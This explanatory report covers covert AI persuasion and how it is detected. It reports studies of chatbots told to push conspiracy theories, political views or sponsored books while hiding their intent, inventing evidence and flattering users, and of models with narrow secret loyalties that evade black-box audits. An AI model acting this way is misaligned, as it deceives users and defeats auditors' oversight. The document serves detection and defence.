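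Detecting AI mainly helps against fake people and fake recordings. It doesn't show whether a claim is true, and honest campaigns may use the same tools as dishonest ones. People who use a slanted chatbot already know that it is AI, so detection doesn't help them notice the slant.

### Replies that seem helpful

People often judge a chatbot by whether it was pleasant and informative, and a deceptive chatbot can do well on both. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the model before learning that it might have misled them.

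| Participants' rating | Model promoting the theory | Model debunking it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave new information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Adversarial (−2) to collaborative (+2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Unbiased (−2) to biased (+2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Rise in trust in AI (on a scale of 1 to 7) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The difference in perceived bias could easily be due to chance, while the other differences were statistically clear. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but slightly more among people the model had misled. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, the ratings were similar, although the difference in trust was no longer clear.

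The likely explanation is that participants had chosen theories they half believed, so a model that promoted the theory supported their suspicions, while one that debunked it contradicted them. The promoting model could also invent evidence, which participants would not have heard before.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, looked more closely at what makes a conversation feel good. Most of their 616 participants in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for around ten minutes, while a comparison group only recorded their own views. The researchers instructed the model to hold that feminism had gone too far or not far enough, or gave it no position, but did not tell it to persuade anyone.

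On a scale of 0 to 10, the "not far enough" model moved opinion 0.96 points towards its position, and the "too far" model moved it 0.38 points the other way. The model with no assigned position also moved opinion 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Participants nevertheless found all three about equally persuasive, so their impressions were a poor guide to how much their answers had changed.

In 87 to 98% of the conversations, depending on the version, the model flattered participants or avoided really challenging them. This had no detectable link to changes in opinion, but it was associated with how much participants enjoyed the conversation and how much they felt the model agreed with them. Frantzi and colleagues warn that satisfaction may mask influence. Few conversations lacked flattery, so the study could have missed a modest effect on opinion. It also tested only one topic and one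 model, which has since been retired. Still, the study suggests that a company could not detect a slant in its chatbot by checking whether customers were happy.

### What one conversation can't show

A slant created by omission and emphasis is especially hard to see. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers use either a search engine or a chatbot to choose a book, which they would receive after the study. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. In some groups, they told the chatbot to steer people towards those books.

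The chatbots could usually promote sponsored books without lying. Outright fabrications were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote sponsored books, it wrote 67 more words about them on average and attached caveats or warnings to the other books much more often. Lukewarm descriptions of the other books predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored books did, although the researchers did not vary these techniques separately.

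A customer who read one such reply would see one book recommended warmly and a few others described with reservations, as an honest bookseller might do. The researchers could recognise the slant because they had chosen the sponsored books at random, so those books did not deserve better descriptions than the rest.

The same problem arises with political questions. Suppose a fair chatbot's answers favour each of two candidates half the time, while a slanted one favours candidate A 60% of the time. The chance that most of five independent answers favour A is 50% with the fair chatbot and 68% with the slanted one, so a user who saw only those five could not tell which chatbot they had. Someone who collected about 200 answers from different users could tell about four times in five.

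Users can't easily compare what a chatbot tells different people because their conversations are private. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert chatbot argued for basic income with its opponents and against it with its supporters. Two friends on opposite sides could have discovered this by comparing transcripts, but they would have had no reason to do so. A campaign that put contradictory leaflets through neighbours' doors would be much more likely to be discovered. Outside researchers also have difficulty because, as Salvi and colleagues point out, these systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives and logs.

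A model can also behave normally except in narrow circumstances. Lamerton and Roger built such models for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), and outside testing mostly failed to expose them.

### Claims that lose their source

When a chatbot repeats a claim in its own words, it removes clues that a careful reader might have used to judge it. Someone who found the false video about James Talarico on X could see that it came from a new account, and might have noticed something odd about the face or voice. People who read the video's accusation in a chatbot's answer had none of these clues. They read it in the same calm prose the chatbot uses for train times and recipes, and they couldn't allow for the source's motives, as visitors to a campaign's website can.

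### When people do notice

There is good evidence that suspicion weakens AI persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026, later published in *PNAS Nexus*) tested 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed the belief with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to change their mind without inventing evidence.

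Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One group also read true information about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

| What participants read first | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
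| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with the information about OpenAI's chief executive | 0.86 |

The strongest message reduced persuasion by 28% and cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. Participants who saw it wrote more and argued back more. A general notice that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect.

A different general warning worked much better in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. This kind of warning cut persuasion by about 48%. Telling people which way the model would argue made no clear further difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice may have worked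 less well because it described a flaw that developers were trying to correct, while Orchinik and Rand described a deliberate attempt to influence the listener.

People can also become suspicious without any warning, as some users of the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment apparently did.

### Strength against concealment

Velez and colleagues argue that a company faces a trade-off, because stronger persuasion is easier to notice. To check this, they generated new replies to the opening messages of 437 covert conversations, using the openly persuasive instructions. A model that predicts which replies users will prefer scored the new replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert replies to the same messages.

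The book experiment tested the trade-off more directly, because one group used a chatbot told to promote sponsored books and hide that it was doing so. Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and detection in the table is the share of those books that really were, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias counted as zero.

| How people searched for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
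|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that only listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

A person picking at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. Hiding the chatbot's intent halved its gain over chance, from about 41 percentage points to 21, and roughly halved detection. The researchers recruited the concealment group a few weeks after the group with the ordinary promoting chatbot, so the comparison is slightly weaker than if they had recruited both at the same time. Still, the difference is large and in the direction the trade-off predicts.

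But the trade-off gives little protection if people don't notice even forceful persuasion. Only 22% of those who used the openly promoting chatbot reported any bias. A company willing to accept that risk of detection would not need to use the weaker, hidden version.

Noticing doesn't always help, either. The labels and warning reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by less than 6 points, which could be due to chance. Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. After the researchers explained everything, the share keeping a book fell by about 5 points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted books, and most of those who had first kept theirs still wanted it. Warnings about politics seem to have a very different effect. One possible reason is that a promoted novel can still be enjoyable, so a reader loses little by accepting the advice. People may react more strongly to an attempt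 to change their political views, especially one that seems to come from the other side.

The conspiracy experiments suggest a more worrying exception. The model promoting conspiracy theories moved beliefs by 12 to 14 points, yet participants rated it no more biased than the model debunking them. Deception that confirms what someone already suspects can apparently have a strong effect without seeming especially biased. The evidence is incomplete, however, because both models were trying to persuade. Participants might have rated both as more biased than an ordinary chatbot, which the experiments didn't include.

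The trade-off also matters less when users raise the subject themselves and expect a long answer, or when a deceiver needs to stay hidden only briefly, as with a false takeover rumour.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss something real as fake. A politician caught on a genuine recording can exploit this by calling it a deepfake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend".

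*The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans on whether politicians gain support by dismissing true stories as misinformation. Participants learned about a real political scandal, and some then saw a made-up response in which the politician called the story misinformation. When participants had only read about the scandal, the false denial raised support for the politician, and it worked better than an apology or silence. It had little effect when they had watched a video of what the politician had said.

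Video may offer less protection now, because these experiments came before generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2. People also mistake real material for fake. Participants in Sarfraz and colleagues' study judged 36% of real clips and about half of real nature footage to be AI-generated. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study judged 33% of real voices to be AI-generated. These rates probably overstate everyday doubt, because participants had to judge every item and knew that some were fake.

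If people were that suspicious all the time, most of the recordings they rejected would be real. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 recordings are clones and listeners judge them as accurately as they did in the voice experiment:

*clones rejected = 10 × 0.608 = about 6*

*real recordings rejected = 990 × 0.326 = about 323*

Listeners would dismiss more than 50 genuine recordings for every voice clone they caught. If they knew that clones were rare, they would presumably reject fewer recordings but also miss more clones.

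Teaching people to look for fakes can make them worse at telling real images from fake ones. In a study by Guo and colleagues, general training on the flaws in AI-made faces helped participants recognise most kinds of fake, but for three of the five generators it also made them more likely to reject real photographs. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, overall accuracy on single images fell from 88% to 81%. Training on the flaws of one particular generator didn't have this drawback, but outside an experiment people rarely know which generator made an image. For voices, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not make them better at telling real speech from fake.

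Suspicion of chatbots has a similar drawback. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the model was instructed to stay truthful and defended the view of most academic economists, so the participants who had learned to distrust it kept more of their mistaken beliefs.

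## How covert influence can be detected and weakened

A single slanted answer or fake comment usually looks ordinary, so most detection methods compare many of them or look for other evidence, such as a record of where a file came from. Each method covers only part of the problem, because slanted chatbots, fake accounts and forged videos have to be detected in different ways.

### Matched questions for chatbots

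A tester can check whether a chatbot favours one party by giving it matching requests about both sides, such as criticising gun control and criticising gun rights. The tester scores each answer for how fully it engages, how many caveats it adds and how warm its tone is, then subtracts one score from the other. A single pair proves little because replies vary by chance, but over many pairs a fair chatbot's average difference should be close to zero.

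Suppose a tester scores 50 pairs out of 10, and answers that help the left score 0.4 points higher on average. If the differences have an SD of 1.2, the test is:

*t = average difference ÷ (SD ÷ √number of pairs) = 0.4 ÷ (1.2 ÷ √50) = about 2.4*

A fair chatbot would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, only about 2% of the time. With five pairs, t would be about 0.7, and the tester couldn't distinguish the slant from chance.

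An average can also hide a slant when shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out, as they would for Grok after xAI changed its instructions in July 2025 and some answers moved right while others moved left. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by scoring how differently a model treated the two halves of each pair, whichever side benefited.

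Researchers built 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each. An AI judge compared the two answers using a list of 38 slanting techniques, such as leaving out context or demanding more proof from one side. The judge also rated how helpful each answer was on its own. The helpfulness rating is necessary because a model could otherwise look balanced by refusing to commit to anything.

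GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity that covered ten kinds of harm. When it was asked for the same about Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter critique of particular laws and movements.

| Model | Balance between paired answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
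| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

These percentages are average scores, so 61.5% doesn't mean that 61.5% of the pairs were balanced.

### Training a model to be consistent

The second row of the table shows the result of training Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,000 prompts. For the prompts about balance, Phan and colleagues first generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic. A judge then placed each of the model's own answers on a scale between the two, and the training gave the highest reward to the midpoint. To stop the model from becoming evasive, they multiplied two scores:

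*reward = score for balance × score for helpfulness*

A perfectly balanced answer that avoided the question therefore earned very little. The other half of the prompts rewarded helpfulness alone.

The trained model beat every leading model in the comparison on both measures. It also improved from 82% to 98% on a separate test of whether models help both sides equally. The researchers used different AI judges for training and for the final scores, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned one judge's preferences. They didn't test whether people who talked to the trained model changed their opinions less.

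The training defines balance as the midpoint between two generated answers. If one answer is more extreme than the other, the model learns a slant, and a company could choose such pairs deliberately. Equal treatment can also be inaccurate when the evidence favours one side. The method is more reliable for commercial slants, because a tester can describe two investment funds identically and swap only the owners' names.

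Matched questions work only if the tester reaches the same product that customers use, including its system prompt. They may also miss a slant that depends on the user. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues argued against whatever each person already believed, so a tester who expressed no opinion might have found nothing. Testers can reduce this problem by posing as users with different views and longer histories. Reading a model's written reasoning may also fail to reveal a concealed political instruction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that models often left out factors that had changed their decisions on loans and job applications.

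### Looking for coordination

To find fake participants, platforms can look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. This works better than judging posts one at a time, because each post can look genuine while the influence appears only in the overall pattern, as *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) points out. Schroeder and colleagues add that looking for coordination means platforms don't have to decide which opinions are true.

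Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested this approach on about a million real messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service. They added invented campaigns to their copy of the data, so they knew exactly which channels were fake. One detector used a language model to find posts with similar meanings, even when one was in English and the other in Russian. It scored each pair of channels by:

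*coordination = matching posts ÷ √(posts by the first channel × posts by the second)*

Dividing the number of matches by posting volume matters because busy news channels inevitably cover the same events. Two channels with 2,000 posts each and 40 matches score 0.02, while two with 100 posts each and 10 matches score 0.10.

| What the detector compared | Campaigns it found |
|---|---|
| Identical text | Only those that copied text |
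| Shared links | Only those that shared a link |
| Time of posting | Only those that posted at the same moments |
| Similar words | Most, but less reliably when the campaign was small or the news was busy |
| Similar meaning | All the loud ones, but few of the quiet ones |

Loud campaigns pushed their message four times a day from each channel, and quiet ones once a day. At most one of the ten channels that the best detector ranked as most suspicious came from a quiet campaign.

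To catch 80% of the channels in the quiet campaign that was hardest to detect, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of genuine channels. It wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat each other were the most likely to look like a campaign. Some groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a platform that acted on such flags could silence one political community much more than another.

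Ordinary people can also act in unison without planning to, as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes. For example, supporters of a candidate may all post within minutes of a debate. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) suggests another clue, a change in an account's behavior over time. This could expose a farming page that an operator buys and turns into a news outlet, but an innocent owner's interests may also change.

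Detection may become harder as more real people write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which one language model wrote for all the ordinary channels. Those channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real channels did, and every detector failed. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because real users use different models and have different things to say.

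### Why false alarms matter

Even an accurate detector can flag more real people than fakes, because most accounts are real. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are fake. A test catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real accounts:

*fakes flagged = 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000*

*real people flagged = 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900*

More than half of the flagged accounts belong to real people. That share depends heavily on how common fake accounts are and how often the test makes mistakes.

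| Share of accounts that are fake | Real accounts wrongly flagged | Fakes flagged | Real people flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

At the error rates for the Telegram campaign that was hardest to detect, a platform of this size would flag about 164,000 real accounts to find 8,000 fakes. A second test helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Tests of wording and timing, for example, would probably both wrongly flag an activist group that posts the same slogans at the same time.

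A flag on an account is a reason to investigate it, not to ban it immediately. In the meantime, platforms could stop counting likes from suspicious accounts when they rank posts, which would weaken a false impression of majority support without silencing anyone. Schroeder and colleagues recommend this, along with optional filters that let users hide posts from suspected swarms. They also want platforms to tell people promptly when their accounts have been flagged, so that mistakes can be corrected.

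Platforms could also ask users to prove they are human. Schroeder and colleagues accept that this has serious limits, because millions of people lack identification, dissidents may need anonymity and operators can hijack verified accounts. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously and charging small fees. A fee of a dollar a month would cost someone with 1,000 fake accounts $12,000 a year, which might deter a petty fraudster but not a government.

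### Provenance records, watermarks and labels

Provenance means a verifiable record of where content came from. The main system, Content Credentials, attaches data to a file that can show which camera took a picture, what software edited it or which AI system made it, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. A digital signature reveals tampering with the record, but it can't stop someone from removing the record.

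A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive when the attached data is lost. Google's SynthID marks images, audio and video made with Google's AI tools. The EBU, which represents public broadcasters, says heavy compression or editing can make the mark hard to detect. SynthID can't identify a fake made with another company's tools unless that company uses it too.

Labels are notices that platforms show to users. A platform may add one after reading a provenance record or watermark, or it may ask users to declare AI use when they post. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram is putting more of this responsibility on the people who post. This may help with careless users, but someone trying to deceive voters has no reason to declare AI use. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency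 labels* that X began testing automatic labels in November.

Platforms often fail to label even content that carries a mark. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit in March 2026, with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

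| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Companies use different formats, which explains part of the failure. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they didn't read the data field Meta used. An executive at Adobe, which helped create the standard, told Indicator that some platforms also read provenance records for internal purposes without showing them to users.

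Advertisers rarely disclose AI use. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study of 509 brands by Resemble AI, a company in the AI-media business. Such a low rate suggests that self-declaration barely works, although some of the flagged files may be false alarms, and most ordinary advertisers are not trying to deceive anyone about politics or shares.

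A missing record or watermark therefore proves nothing. Many real photographs have neither, and many fakes come from tools that add no mark. Suppose 95% of genuine videos and 98% of fakes lack a provenance record. Finding no record changes the odds that a video is fake by a factor of:

*0.98 ÷ 0.95 = about 1.03*

A viewer who thought the video was 50% likely to be fake should now think it is about 51% likely.

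A valid provenance record is more informative, though it doesn't show that a caption is true. A real photograph of one protest can have a valid record and still mislead people who think it shows another. Provenance is most useful to honest people who want to prove that something is genuine. For example, a company could sign its announcements so that investors and trading software could check a supposed takeover bid before acting on it.

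### What the EU now requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these measures compulsory. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed some of the Act's duties, but not most of its transparency duties (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Chatbots must tell users that they are AI | 2 August 2026 |
| People and companies that publish deepfakes must label them | 2 August 2026 |
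| New AI systems must mark their output in a form that software can read | 2 August 2026 |
| Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 must do the same | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems must meet extra safety duties | 2 December 2027 |

Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the dates for marking, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the date for high-risk systems. The Act counts AI meant to influence votes as high-risk, so the last row covers it, and the extra duties for such systems will not apply for another year.

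Companies that fail to mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how to comply. It also covers the labelling of AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, and treats satire and human-reviewed text separately. More than 180 organisations had signed the code by early August.

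The rules don't reach the most determined deceivers. Someone outside the EU can make a deepfake with a tool that doesn't mark its output and post it anonymously. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* points out that if someone strips the mark from a deepfake, it may be unclear which companies are liable. The duty to identify a chatbot as AI also does little about a hidden slant, because it doesn't tell users whose side the chatbot's instructions favour.

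Early compliance was also poor. The Act and a California law that took effect the same day require AI companies to offer public tools for detecting their own output, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Indicator reported ten days later that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one. Companies may have improved their tools since then.

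### Warning the listener

People can also learn to resist a slanted chatbot without any change to the chatbot. Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning cut persuasion by about 48%. In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In their second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The researchers chose at random who saw the warning. The model usually argued against the participant's starting opinion, and each conversation lasted at least three exchanges.

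The 95% interval for the combined result runs from 36.8% to 59.5%. On a 100-point scale, the reduction was 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, although the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance. The combined reduction was 2.1 points, while people who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so one can't simply be divided by the other, but the benefit may be smaller on some topics than the headline figure suggests.

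The warning did not clearly reduce people's general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. But the researchers did not test whether the warning made people resist accurate arguments too, as happened when DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants that ChatGPT was biased. Everyone read the warning just before the conversation, so its effect could be much weaker a month later. A company that wanted to mislead its users would be unlikely to warn them, so schools, election authorities or regulators would have to supply the warning or require companies to do so.

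A longer lesson may also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people did a 15-minute exercise in which they played the part of a model in training, and this made them less susceptible to persuasive AI. The exercise also raised their self-reported knowledge of AI, but that increase didn't explain the protection, so a course that only makes people feel better informed might not work.

### What developers can and can't prevent

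A developer can train a model to refuse dishonest requests, tell it to use only accurate claims, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, refusals and accuracy rules made some models much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But these two measures do little to prevent a model from misleading people with selected facts, or to block harmful requests that look innocent, such as one to shorten a newspaper article.

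Account bans slow an operator down and expose some of its methods, but the operator may switch to other tools. The planners of the campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently did so after ChatGPT refused to help.

None of these measures constrains someone who runs an altered open-weight model. That operator controls the system prompt, can remove the refusals and has no account that an AI provider could close. Consistency training can also be undone, since Phan and colleagues cite research showing that light fine-tuning can move a model to almost any political position. Watermarks that the model's software adds are easy to leave out. The operator still needs accounts, advertisements or websites to reach people, so measures by platforms, search engines and banks matter more in these cases.

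### Who can check, and what they can't see

Journalists and researchers can upload their own AI-made files to check whether they get labelled, and they need no one's permission to do so. Academics, charities and rival companies can put matched questions to a chatbot almost as easily. They can find a slant this way, but they can't tell whether anyone intended it because they can't see the chatbot's system prompt, its training data or what it tells real users. A company could let outside researchers study a random sample of conversations with names removed, but it would also have to protect private details that people mention in passing.

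Fake accounts are harder to study from outside. Platforms hold the login records, device data and payment details that can connect accounts, whereas researchers mostly see public posts. Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts are fake, so they often rely on lists of accounts that platforms have removed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that these lists are incomplete and over-represent the kinds of campaign that platforms already know how to find. A detector that does well on a platform's list may therefore miss a new kind of campaign. Telegram publishes no such lists.

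Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", in which universities, charities and international bodies would share evidence and give approved researchers access to protected data. They also want public audits of platforms' detectors. They warn that governments could misuse badly designed rules to punish particular platforms, and that politicians who benefit from manipulation may not want to stop it.

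European regulators now have more power than outside researchers. The EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act's transparency rules and its ban on harmful manipulation in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI companies. An employee who has read a secret political instruction could report it directly, while an outside tester might need to ask hundreds of questions to find only signs of it.
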